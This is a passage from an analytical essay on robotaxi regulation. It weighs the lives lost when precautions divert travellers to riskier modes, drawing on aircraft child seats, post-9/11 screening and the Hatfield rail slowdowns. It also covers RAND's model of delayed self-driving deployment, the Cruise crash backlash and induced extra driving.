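| Pedestrians stepping out | Too small to measure | Matters when most cars are certain to stop |

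The cost of blockages per mile driven depends on how often they happen. One ten-minute blockage every 10,000 miles, on a street like the one above, would cost other people about 4 cents a mile. Companies know where and for how long each of their cars has stopped, so a regulator could ask for this data along with the crash reports.

Clusters of robotaxis can cause problems well before robotaxis make up much of a city's traffic. A researcher who worked on *Regulating Robotaxis* was riding in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it would not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind.

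The article considers both a tax per mile and congestion pricing for robotaxis, and argues that governments will find it easier to impose rules on a few fleets than on millions of car owners. A per-mile tax is a poor way to price the delays that caution causes, because it would charge a car that keeps a long gap the same at three in the morning, when the gap delays nobody, as in the evening rush. A charge that varies with time and place would match the delays more closely, and would give the company a reason to shorten its gaps in queues and keep them long elsewhere. But if human drivers paid nothing for the delays they cause, the charge would also make robotaxis more expensive relative to ordinary cars, and some riders would go back to driving.

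## What happens when a safer way to travel is made slower or dearer

When a robotaxi becomes slower or more expensive, some of its riders go back to cars with human drivers. Transport researchers use the term diversion for trips that move to another mode because the first became slower, more expensive or unavailable. A precaution that diverts trips to a more dangerous mode can cause more deaths than it prevents. Robotaxis are too new to provide a clear example, but planes and trains provide several.

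### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. A child seat gives better protection in a crash, but parents usually have to buy an extra ticket to use one. In the early 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to require child seats. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported the plan and dismissed the worry that parents would drive instead, saying that "no data support this argument".

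Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems*, calculated what share of families would have to switch to the road before the rule cost more lives than it saved. They started with the lives that child seats could save. Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year, and 27.7 passengers died for every 100 million boardings, so about 1.8 young children a year would die if they faced the average passenger's risk. Only 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that anyone survived, where a child seat might help. In those crashes, the researchers assumed that a child in a seat had half the average passenger's risk, and a child on a lap had 2.5 times the risk of a child in a seat. The seat therefore removes 0.75 of the average risk:

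lives saved per year = 1.8 × 0.3 × 0.75 = about 0.4

Next they calculated the deaths on the road. Each flight given up adds about 300 miles of driving, so if all these families drove, they would cover 1.95 billion extra miles. At the national rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 29 deaths. Having three people in the car instead of the usual 1.6 raises the figure by about half, to 44. But parents on a family trip are mostly sober, around 30 and driving on good highways, which cuts the risk by about 70 percent and leaves 12.9 deaths. By not flying, the same families would avoid 5.4 deaths in the air.

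break-even share = 0.405 ÷ (12.9 − 5.4) = 5.4 percent

The rule would save lives overall only if fewer than 5.4 percent of families switched from flying to driving. That threshold rises to about 13 percent if families drive only 200 miles in place of each flight, and falls to about 1 percent if the parents are no safer than average drivers. Newman and colleagues thought the threshold was unlikely to exceed 15 percent, but they did not estimate how many families would actually switch. Even if none did, the rule would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented, assuming a $200 ticket for each child.

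In 1995 the FAA estimated that about 20 percent of families would drive instead of flying if it required child seats on planes. It eventually decided not to require them. Sanders, Weisman and Li (2008) use that decision to teach students about cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for one thing when the price of another rises by 1 percent. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs Related to Requiring the Use of Child Restraint Systems* (2011) confirmed the decision with newer figures. Buying the extra ticket would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45 percent. The agency assumed that a third of families would switch to driving on trips under 500 miles, and 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, 14 percent would switch, adding 6.4 billion miles of driving and 72 deaths over ten years, while the seats would save at most one infant.

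Flying had become so much safer by then that the seats could prevent almost no deaths. If 72 people die when 14.2 percent of families switch to driving, one family in 500 switching is enough to cancel out a single life saved. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the agency's assumptions were far off. A regulator in this position can imagine the infant who would have lived but not the families who would have died on the road. Bishai (2003), in an editorial published with Newman's study, drew the same contrast between identifiable air tragedies and a larger number of predictable car crashes.

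The weak point is the assumed share of families who would switch from flying to driving, which nobody had observed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and had long recommended compulsory child seats on planes, challenged that assumption in its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004). Its staff looked at three periods when flying fell sharply: the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the Gulf War of 1991, and the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. Deaths in cars and light trucks fell in all three years. Between 2000 and 2002, when the number of passengers boarding flights fell by 8.3 percent, deaths of children under five in vehicles fell from 539 to 472.

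These totals can't settle the question. The FAA's 72 deaths come to about seven a year, too few to see in a national total that changes by far more for other reasons, and many of the dead would be parents. The safety board's staff had a better point about prices, noting that planes in 2003 flew about a quarter empty and that airlines could discount a child's ticket. If parents pay nothing extra, they have no reason to drive. By 2011 planes were 83 percent full, so empty seats had become harder to find. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA had found it far better to let a family use the seat next to them whenever it is empty than to impose a requirement.

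### Airport security after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made Americans afraid to fly, and the security measures that followed made flying slower. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, separated the effects of fear and slower security on passenger numbers by using the dates on which airports began to screen all checked bags. Chicago O'Hare started in September 2002, New York's JFK in late October, and Atlanta around New Year. Because fear of another attack was national, the researchers could isolate the effect of screening by comparing changes in passenger numbers between airports that had started and those that had not, a method called difference-in-differences.

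A local problem at one airport could still have distorted the result, so passengers changing planes served as a comparison group. They flew from the same airport on the same flights but did not have their bags screened there. Their numbers did not change significantly when screening began, while the number of passengers starting their journey there fell by about 6 percent on average, by 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports, and by about 16 percent on trips under 500 miles from those airports. Airlines did not change their fares or schedules in response to baggage screening, so neither explains the fall. When federal staff took over the checks on passengers themselves, passenger numbers barely changed.

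The 6 percent drop is net of any passengers whom the screening reassured, so inconvenience alone probably had a larger effect. But the study covers only the first few months. After the start of 2003 there were no unscreened airports left to compare, and Blalock and colleagues expected passengers to return as airports invested in faster equipment.

They also checked whether a short delay could plausibly put off so many people. A typical one-way trip took about six hours from door to door, and the fare was $180. With time valued at $25 an hour, the generalized cost (fare plus time) was $330. If screening added half an hour, that cost rose by $12.50, or 3.8 percent. Multiplying by a price elasticity of −1.6 gives a 6 percent fall in demand, which matches the data. This check understates the effect, because the elasticity describes responses to the fare alone, and $12.50 is 7 percent of the fare.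 That would imply an 11 percent fall, so a delay of about 15 minutes would have been enough to explain the data.

*On the Impacts of September 11th on Intercity Passenger Travel* uses a survey-based model that suggests a similar sensitivity. In the model, air travel's share on three intercity routes was 41 percent when inspections took an hour and 46 percent when they took half an hour, so about one-eighth more people flew with the shorter inspections.

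#### How many people died on the road

Blalock and colleagues estimated that baggage screening led to about 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002:

3.2 million trips not flown × 2.7 flights per trip × 15 deaths per million flights = about 129

The estimate of 15 extra road deaths per million lost flights is doubtful. It comes from the researchers' separate work on the period after the September 11 attacks, and it is much higher than the extra driving can explain. If each lost flight adds Newman's 300 miles of driving, at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a million lost flights would add 4.5 deaths even if every passenger drove alone. The total for the quarter would then be about 39, or fewer because some people stayed at home. Frightened or tired people may have driven worse than usual after the attacks, but there is less reason to expect this of travellers avoiding a queue a year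 later. The death toll is therefore only a rough guess, though the fall in passengers is well established.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated that fear and inconvenience together caused 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total. The 129 deaths from baggage screening come to 43 a month, about one-eighth as many. Even the larger effect is hard to see in yearly totals, because three months at 327 deaths add up to between 2 and 3 percent of a year's American road deaths. That could easily be lost in the trends that the safety board's staff charted.

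The screening estimate is the more useful of the two for pricing caution, because a robotaxi that takes a longer route makes a trip less convenient, as baggage screening did, without frightening passengers.

### Slow trains after Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a train travelling at 185 km/h derailed near Hatfield, north of London, after a cracked rail broke apart. The crash killed four people and injured more than 70, according to Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. Railtrack, which owned the track, feared similar cracks in hundreds of miles of rail and immediately imposed speed restrictions across the network. Replacing the rail took more than two years, according to *Remembering Hatfield*, by the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB. In *Putting railways in their place on the risk map* (2000), a commentator in The Independent described taking a train that ran at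 less than half its speed of a few weeks before.

Railtrack had some reason for alarm. Engineers had found the same type of cracking in rails that had been in use for less than a year, according to the trade magazine Railway Gazette. But derailments caused by broken rails had killed only two people between a crash in 1967 and the one at Hatfield. Another trade magazine, Passenger Transport, says the restrictions covered too much track and set speeds too low.

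Passengers left the railway, and a BBC report from the time cites an estimate by The Times that this had cost the industry about £200 million. The report also describes extra pressure on crowded roads. Railway Gazette had predicted that passengers would move to the roads, where more than twice as many people died every day as had died in the crash. That comparison doesn't measure how many more people died because of the slow trains.

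Estimating that number requires knowing the risk of each journey that switched. Evans and Addison (2009), in *Interactions Between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain*, calculated this risk from travel surveys and casualty records. A car traveller was about ten times as likely to die as a rail passenger per kilometre, but only 2.3 times as likely from door to door. Rail passengers walk an average of 0.9 km per journey to and from stations, which accounts for 65 percent of their risk of death, and people who drive instead avoid most of that walking. Including deaths among other people, each billion journeys that moved from rail to car would add about 98 deaths.

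At that rate, about 41 million journeys would have had to switch from rail to road to match the four deaths at Hatfield. Evans and Addison's revenue figures give an average fare of about £3.75, so a loss of £200 million is about 53 million journeys. If all those passengers had driven, about five more people would have died. But 39 percent of rail journeys were by people without a car or a driving licence, and if that share of the lost passengers stayed at home, about three would have died. Diversion in the first weeks may therefore have killed about as many people as the crash did. This estimate is rough because it relies on a newspaper's figure and an average fare, but it makes a death toll in the hundreds from those weeks very unlikely.

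The passengers who stayed on the slow trains probably lost more in total. People made about 18 million train journeys a week in Britain. If we assume, for illustration, that each took ten minutes longer, passengers lost about 3 million hours a week. Using the US federal government's values for travel time and for preventing a death, that lost time is worth about as much as preventing five deaths a week.

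Higher fares can also divert passengers. Evans and Addison modelled an expensive train protection system that would cut rail passengers' deaths by 10 percent and raise fares by 5 percent. For every billion journeys, it would prevent 1.26 deaths directly, but replacement car journeys would add 2.63. Fewer rail journeys and less walking to stations would prevent another 1.18, leaving a net increase of 0.19 deaths. If the people who switched were 25 percent safer in cars than the average traveller, the system would save a few lives. The better argument against the system is its price, about £130 million a year. A British minister estimated that saving a life cost about £10 million on the railways and £100,000 on the roads, according to Hansard (2004), the parliamentary record. A smaller package that cut all rail deaths by 10 percent and raised fares by 0.5 percent would keep about 95 percent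 of its benefit after some passengers switched to cars.

### When diversion costs lives

The danger of switching to a less safe way to travel depends on the difference in risk over the whole trip, which can be much smaller than the difference between the vehicles. *Greater use of railways saves lives, lots of them* calculates that moving all British rail travel to the roads would add about 125 deaths a year, because no passengers died in 25 billion miles of rail travel in 2024/25 and about five people die per billion passenger miles by road. The calculation leaves out the risk of walking to the station, which would cut the figure considerably. The difference was much larger for American families who gave up flying in 2011, since the risk on the plane was close to zero and they drove hundreds of miles instead.

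Whether travellers switch to driving also depends on how practical it is for the trip. By the FAA's figures, private vehicles carried 95 percent of American trips under 500 miles but only 31 percent of those between 1,000 and 1,499 miles. The agency therefore expected travellers on short trips to switch most, and baggage screening did reduce short air trips most. Where driving is less convenient, people may travel less instead. The psychologist López-Rousseau found that after bombs killed train passengers in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise.

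Enough travellers must also switch because of the added cost or delay. In Evans and Addison's model, a 5 percent rise in fares moves about 1.5 percent of rail journeys to cars, or 0.3 percent for each 1 percent increase. The FAA's guess for families with infants works out to the same 0.3, which makes the guess look less arbitrary than its critics suggested, though the two estimates cover different groups in different countries.

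Finally, a precaution is more likely to backfire when the safer mode already has few deaths. Making a dangerous vehicle safer can save many of the people who keep using it, and some of those who switch to another mode may be no worse off. A slight improvement in airliner safety saves almost nobody, and each person who switches faces a much larger increase in risk.

The way an authority applies a precaution can change how many people stop using a safer way to travel. Seven American airports installed baggage scanners behind the check-in desk, where they did not delay passengers, and Blalock and colleagues counted those airports as having no added inconvenience. A robotaxi company can similarly take precautions where riders will not notice them, for example by checking for road closures before a car sets out instead of stopping halfway.

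### Whether robotaxis fit the pattern

Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 percent below that of human drivers, or about 65 percent below after accounting for the empty miles between passengers. At 65 percent, a rider who switches to their own car becomes almost three times as likely to be in an injury crash. That is a larger increase than a British rail passenger faced in switching to a car, measured door to door. Nobody yet knows how the death rates compare.

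But city trips are short. The FAA's figures imply one extra death for about every 157,000 family trips that move from air to road, because each adds more than 500 miles of driving. At Americans' death rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, there is roughly one death for every 20 million five-mile city trips, so even a robotaxi that never killed anyone could prevent no more than that. Injury crashes are more common, and with the 65 percent gap, riders who switch to their own cars have about one more for every 80,000 five-mile trips. If Waymo had shut down in California for all of September 2025, and riders had instead driven five miles for each of its million paid trips, there would have been about 12 more injury crashes.

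A human-driven car is an even closer substitute for a robotaxi than driving is for flying. Another app offers the same trip within minutes, and many riders own a car. Yet small delays may drive away few riders. Lyft's customers made only about 2 percent fewer requests when their wait grew by half, and many Waymo riders already pay more and wait longer than they would with Uber. A storm pause or a late launch, however, removes every rider, including those least sensitive to delays.

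Some of those riders will not travel by car instead, because some Waymo trips probably replace a bus ride, a walk or an evening at home. The risks of these alternatives vary widely, as Evans and Addison's rates for Britain in 2003 show.

| Mode | Traveller deaths per billion passenger-km | Deaths of other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Bus or coach | 0.27 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
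| Car or taxi | 2.70 | 0.88 | 3.57 |
| Bicycle | 25.3 | 0.59 | 25.9 |
| Walking | 41.7 | 0 | 41.7 |

If a robotaxi's total risk were 65 percent below an ordinary car's, it would be about 1.25. A rider who switched to the bus would then be much safer personally, but the trip's total risk would be slightly higher because buses hit pedestrians and other road users. A rider who stays at home has no travel risk and loses only the value of the trip.

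Suppose 60 of every 100 riders who give up a robotaxi take a human-driven car, 25 take the bus and 15 stay at home. Their average risk for the same distance rises from 1.25 to 2.57, an increase of 1.32. Assuming that all 100 took human-driven cars would put the increase at 2.32 and overstate the harm by about three-quarters. If the riders all either took a human-driven car or stayed at home, deaths would rise only when more than 35 percent took the car.

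Walking can reverse this. If five of the 15 who stay at home walk the same distance instead, the average risk rises to 4.65, because those five account for almost as many deaths as all 60 people in cars. The walking figure includes people over 70, who were almost four times as likely as the average pedestrian to die per kilometre, and it ignores the health benefits of walking. People who walk instead of riding may also choose nearer destinations. Still, an analyst who treats walking as harmless would miss what may be a large part of the cost.

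Between midnight and 6 a.m., British car users were about 11 times as likely to die per kilometre as they were on average, and pedestrians about 21 times. A robotaxi company that has to limit its service would therefore probably do less harm by withdrawing cars at midday than late at night, when people who can't get one are most likely to walk home in the dark or get into a car with a drunk or tired driver.

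Riders may also stay away after the service returns. RSSB writes that passengers' faith in the railway took many years to fully recover after the Hatfield crash, though the crash itself caused some of the loss of faith. A robotaxi rider who buys a car during a long freeway closure is unlikely to sell it when the freeway reopens. In that case, estimates that count only the trips lost during the closure will be too low.

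## Models of how many lives a delayed switch costs

When a company or a regulator postpones a launch, nobody can choose a robotaxi, even a slow one. Some people then die in crashes that a self-driving car would have avoided. No record links their deaths to the decision, so researchers have to estimate the number by comparing two futures with different launch dates. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published the best-known estimate in 2017.

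### How the RAND model works

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates each year's road deaths with and without self-driving cars from the user's guesses about the future. The user has to guess how much Americans would drive without self-driving cars and how quickly ordinary cars would get safer. The other inputs are the self-driving cars' launch year, how fast and how far they spread, how safe they are at launch and later, whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought, and how much extra driving the cars cause.

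The core of the calculation is one multiplication for each year:

lives saved = *D* × *s* × *e*

Self-driving cars save *D* × *s* × *e* lives in a year, where *D* is the number of people who would have died that year without them, *s* is the share of miles they drive, and *e* is how much safer they are than human drivers. If 40,000 people would have died, and self-driving cars drive 10 percent of miles and are 50 percent safer, they save 2,000 lives.

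Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 combinations of assumptions. In each, they compared allowing sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the short term, allowing sales earlier saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the main report, estimates that waiting leads to more than half a million lost lives in some cases and close to zero in the best ones.

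The result holds in all 500 cases, but that does not make it nearly certain, because the cases cover only the futures that Kalra and Groves thought to include. Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, although RAND states that this had no influence on the report.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios in full.

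| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average driver | 10 percent better | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90 percent better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars drive 80 percent of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, most buyers are sceptical at first, so the cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven. In the late scenario they take 30, because people trust a nearly perfect car sooner. The faster uptake does not make up for the lost 20 years.

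A simplified version of the model, with straight-line growth, shows where the totals come from. It assumes that the early cars gain two percentage points of all miles each year until 2060, and that their safety advantage grows evenly from 10 to 90 percent by 2035. Multiplying *s* by *e* for each year and adding up the results through 2070 gives 21, meaning that the cars prevent 21 years' worth of road deaths. The late launch gives 10.8, so the ratio is 1.9 to 1, the same as between RAND's two totals. Dividing each RAND total by the matching figure gives about 53,000 deaths a year without self-driving cars. That is higher than the 2016 toll of more than 37,000, but RAND's scenario has Americans driving more each decade.

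### The assumption that cars learn by driving

The early launch saves more lives largely because the cars improve so much after they go on sale. Kalra and Groves reasoned that the software learns from experience, so cars in widespread use meet more roads and more weather and improve faster than a small test fleet. Under this assumption, the early cars become nearly perfect within 15 years, while cars not yet allowed on sale stay mediocre for much longer. The straight-line version can test both halves of the assumption, using 53,000 deaths a year.

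| Change to the assumptions | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None, early launch in 2020 | 1.1 million |
| None, late launch in 2040 | 570,000 |
| Early cars never get better than 10 percent safer | 130,000 |
| Early cars stop improving at 45 percent safer | 570,000 |
| Cars become nearly perfect in testing by 2035, then launch | 760,000 |
| Cars become nearly perfect in testing by 2025, then launch | 1.1 million |

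If the early cars never improved, launching them in 2020 and relying on them until 2070 would save less than a quarter as many lives as waiting. The early launch would save more lives only if the cars became at least 45 percent safer than human drivers. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect in testing within five years, a short wait would not lead to more deaths. RAND found the same exception, but called such rapid improvement implausible without widespread deployment.

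Waymo's record suggests it was more plausible than that. The company reported 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles, about as far as Americans drive in 70 seconds. It reached that level through years of simulation and test driving with a person at the wheel. The cars would have passed RAND's 75 percent test, on injury crashes at least, before most Americans had seen one.

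But RAND modelled cars that people buy and drive anywhere, while Waymo's cars had learned to drive in a few mapped cities. The freeway closures of 2026 show the limits of this kind of learning, since the same cars did well on city streets. Learning in advance seems to have worked for the roads where the company practised, but other roads may still require learning by driving. That supports opening new kinds of road in small steps, with a trained specialist on board at first, more than it supports either of RAND's two policies.

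### What became of the 2020 launch

In 2020, no carmaker sold a car that could drive itself without supervision. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects that by 2035 only about 4 percent of new personal cars will be able to do so, even under limited conditions. Its summary of the same forecast, *Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s. The Forum now expects large robotaxi services to stay limited to selected cities for another decade.

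In the straight-line scenario, self-driving cars would drive 12 percent of American miles by 2026. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026), Waymo had opened to the public in ten US cities by early 2026. Its cars were then covering about 200 million miles a year, or 0.006 percent of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2016.

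Regulation explains only part of the delay. Every state that Waymo serves has allowed driverless rides, but Waymo still had to build the cars, map the streets and win over riders. The RAND comparison treats the launch date as a regulator's choice. For most of the time since 2020, the technology and its cost probably limited deployment more than the law did, and a regulator who approved everything in 2020 would have achieved little.

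### Estimates of what delay costs now

Estimates of the lives lost to a one-year delay vary widely, depending on whether adoption later catches up. In the straight-line version of the early scenario, self-driving cars save only about 70 lives in their first year, because few people own one. If the launch and every later stage of adoption slip by a year, the total number of lives saved by 2070 falls by 38,000, because it no longer includes the last year of the original schedule, when the cars drive 80 percent of all miles. If companies and buyers catch up afterwards, the loss is much nearer to 70.

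Recent estimates mostly use the short-term count. In *JAMA Surgery*, two Toronto surgeons and their colleagues forecast American road injuries over a decade. If self-driving cars cover 1 percent of miles by 2035 and halve the risk of injury, they prevent more than 67,000 injuries, according to Byford's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If they cover 10 percent of miles and cut the risk by 80 percent, they prevent more than a million. These results follow almost directly from the inputs. About 2.4 million Americans were injured on the roads in 2015. Multiplying that number by ten years, the reduction in risk, and the average share of miles, assuming the share grows steadily, gives 60,000 and 960,000.

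None of the scenarios moved the expected number of injuries outside the margin of error of the forecast without self-driving cars. The cars could still have an effect, but national injury totals vary too much for anyone to see it, just as nobody could see the deaths among families who drove instead of flying. Armaan Malhotra, who led the study, told Howe, in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, that preventing a million injuries would require an aggressive rollout and "a monumental effort". He also pointed out that most of the safety data come from big cities.

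The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* (2026) estimates the deaths caused by delay in Washington, DC. The city passed a law in 2020 requiring a safety study by late 2022, but its transport department missed the deadline, and the city still did not allow driverless rides in March 2026. The dashboard applies an 85 percent reduction to the city's 52 road deaths in 2024, and estimates that Waymo-like cars would prevent 44 deaths a year if they did all the driving, or four if they did 10 percent of it.

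The dashboard comes from self-described advocates of deployment, who list most of its weak points themselves. The 85 percent figure comes from injury crashes, not deaths, and a later study of more miles put it at 79 percent. Robotaxis would also need to take over the whole ride-hailing market and then grow, since ride-hailing accounts for only about 7 percent of driving in the city's core. The choices of death count and start date matter more. Traffic deaths in Washington fell to an estimated 25 in 2025, and using that number halves the result to two a year. The dashboard also counts the delay from January 2023, although Waymo began testing in the city only in April 2024. By its method, the delay had led to about 11 deaths by March 2026. If Waymo had opened a year after testing began, as it did in Los Angeles, and had immediately captured 10 percent of miles, the figure would be about two.

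Interest groups have produced larger estimates. Harger's *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, a 2024 analysis for the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, covers three years in California. Its lowest scenario, in which self-driving cars make up 1.3 percent of cars, saves about 100 lives, according to ITS Digest's *Autonomous Vehicles Would Have Saved Lives in California and New York*. The 1,300 figure is 13 times higher because it assumes more self-driving cars on the road. A report that the self-driving truck company Aurora commissioned projects that faster deployment of self-driving trucks would save nearly 500 lives a year by 2035, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*.

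The present scale of robotaxis provides a check on all of these models. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 200 million miles a year would cause about 2.4 deaths. A fleet of that size that never killed anyone would therefore save two or three lives a year, compared with 36,640 road deaths in 2025. A rule that stopped the fleet from growing tenfold would lead to more than two or three avoidable deaths a year, but only if Waymo was ready to grow that much.

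Some doctors nevertheless argue that the evidence is already strong enough to require action. A neurosurgeon's newspaper essay, which Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes sceptically, compares the situation to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes a similar open letter, whose signatories cite an 85 percent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death. That figure came from 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 39 to 99 percent. Waymo's longer record has since made a large reduction much harder to doubt. The comparison with a trial works well for city streets like those the cars already drive, but there is still little evidence for freeways, snow and country roads.

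### When one crash causes the delay

Kalra and Groves raised the most serious objection to their own result, which is that a crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. Kalra said this could produce "the greatest loss of life over time". Their report concluded that a standard between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect might save the most lives.

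Six years later, a crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, tested the idea. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown under a Cruise car. A person at the wheel would probably have stopped there. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the Cruise car instead dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. Its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it was pulling over to get out of traffic.

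California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. Regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and the company paid the victim roughly $10 million in a settlement. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

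One crash, which a human driver started, helped to end Cruise, one of the two leading American robotaxi companies, within 15 months. Waymo, the other, kept its permits, and robotaxi trips in California continued to grow quickly. Cruise might have kept its permits or got them back sooner if it had shown regulators everything, though General Motors could still have decided it was too expensive.

This changes which precautions the backlash argument supports. A rule that the car must stay still after any contact until someone has checked around it would have addressed what went wrong at Cruise, while a lower cruising speed or a later launch would not. The rule would barely inconvenience riders because contact is so rare, and full and prompt disclosure would not inconvenience them at all.

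The break-even condition is simple if a halt and a precaution both push the whole adoption curve back:

years of delay from the precaution < fall in the chance of a halt × years the halt would last

A precaution that delays adoption by a year is worthwhile on these grounds only if it cuts the chance of a ten-year halt by more than ten percentage points. If a halt would last two years, even a precaution certain to prevent it justifies at most two years of delay. Cruise's experience suggests that a halt may be permanent for one company but short or absent for the industry, so the expected delay avoided is fairly small while several companies are running. It is larger when a single company provides most of the rides, as Waymo now does.

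#### What crashes do to public trust

In May 2018, two months after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, 73 percent of American drivers told the motoring association AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 percent earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The increase cannot be attributed to the Uber crash alone, because a Tesla driver using driver assistance had also died in California that March.

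People's answers to pollsters can also change separately from their behavior. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened this year while their willingness to consider using it rose. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports a similar mix. Cruise lost its permits and funding before its riders had a chance to leave, so the opinions of officials and investors may matter more for delay than those of riders.

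Officials have grown warier in 2026. In November, California banned Waymo from freeways but let its cars stay on city streets, a far narrower penalty than Cruise's. After that ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials called for more control over where driverless cars may go (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

*Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposed Minneapolis ordinance that would put a paid safety monitor in every robotaxi. At an illustrative $16 an hour and two trips an hour, the monitor would add $8 to the cost of each trip, more than the roughly $6 extra that undecided riders in San Francisco seemed willing to pay for a Waymo over a Lyft. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* describes how New York City's mayor let Waymo's testing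 permit expire and the state's governor withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services outside the city.

Safer cars might not change these decisions. De Rugy (2026), in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, cites a count in which labour unions make up 78 percent of the organisations opposing self-driving vehicles and account for close to 70 percent of the money spent, and she attributes the campaign to fear of losing jobs. She favours faster deployment, and the analyst who made the count concedes that his measures are imperfect. But if she is even half right, much of the opposition would remain however carefully the cars drove, and a company that accepted years of extra caution to win over its opponents would gain little.

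### When easier travel adds miles

The other reply to RAND, in Geary and Danks's *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), is that a safer car saves lives only if people don't drive so much more that the extra miles cancel the gain. In their example, Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year and one person dies for every 100 million miles, which makes 30,000 deaths. Self-driving cars that cut this rate by 10 percent would save 3,000 lives a year. But if people also drove 20 percent more, 32,400 would die, 2,400 more than before.

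If a car is safer per mile by a fraction *e*, an increase in driving of *e* ÷ (1 − *e*) cancels the gain. An increase of about 11 percent cancels a 10 percent safety gain, and a doubling cancels a 50 percent gain. RAND's model has an input for extra driving, but Geary and Danks criticize the analysis for mostly emphasizing cases where total mileage stays flat or falls.

Self-driving cars will probably increase the number of miles driven, because people who can read or sleep on the way may accept a longer commute, and people who cannot drive could travel alone. The Conservation Law Foundation (2018) estimated that if a fifth of the vehicles in Massachusetts drove themselves, they would add almost 6 billion miles a year to the state's total of about 50 billion. If all the extra miles came from the self-driving vehicles, each would drive about 60 percent further than the car it replaced, and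 would need to be at least 38 percent safer per mile to keep deaths from rising.

#### The Boston simulation

The most detailed recent estimate is for commuting in Greater Boston. Reimers and Shiller (2025), in *Will New Driving Technologies Change the Value of Public Transportation Investments?*, used data on where people live and work to estimate how much commuters mind a minute at the wheel, a minute sitting on a train, a change of trains and a dollar of fare. Shiller explained the method in an interview with Miller (2026), *Forty Per Cent More Driving*. The model can include a self-driving car that does not exist yet by combining what is known about existing ways of travelling. In the model, its passengers mind each minute as little as they would sitting on a train, but the car uses the road.

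Reimers and Shiller also accounted for traffic by estimating how travel times in rings around Boston lengthen as more cars use the roads. In their model, vehicle miles rise by 40 percent, partly because people move further from their jobs. Shiller gave a range of 30 to 40 percent across versions of the model. Public transport use falls by only about 10 percent, because congestion offsets part of the comfort advantage of self-driving cars.

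With 40 percent more driving, self-driving cars must be at least 29 percent safer than human drivers to avoid adding deaths. If they did all the driving, cars that were 10 percent safer, which is RAND's lower standard, would raise deaths by 26 percent. Cars that were 82 percent safer, which is Waymo's lead over human drivers on injury crashes, would cut deaths by about 75 percent. Extra driving is therefore a strong argument against launching as soon as the cars beat the average driver, but a weak one against launching cars with Waymo's record.

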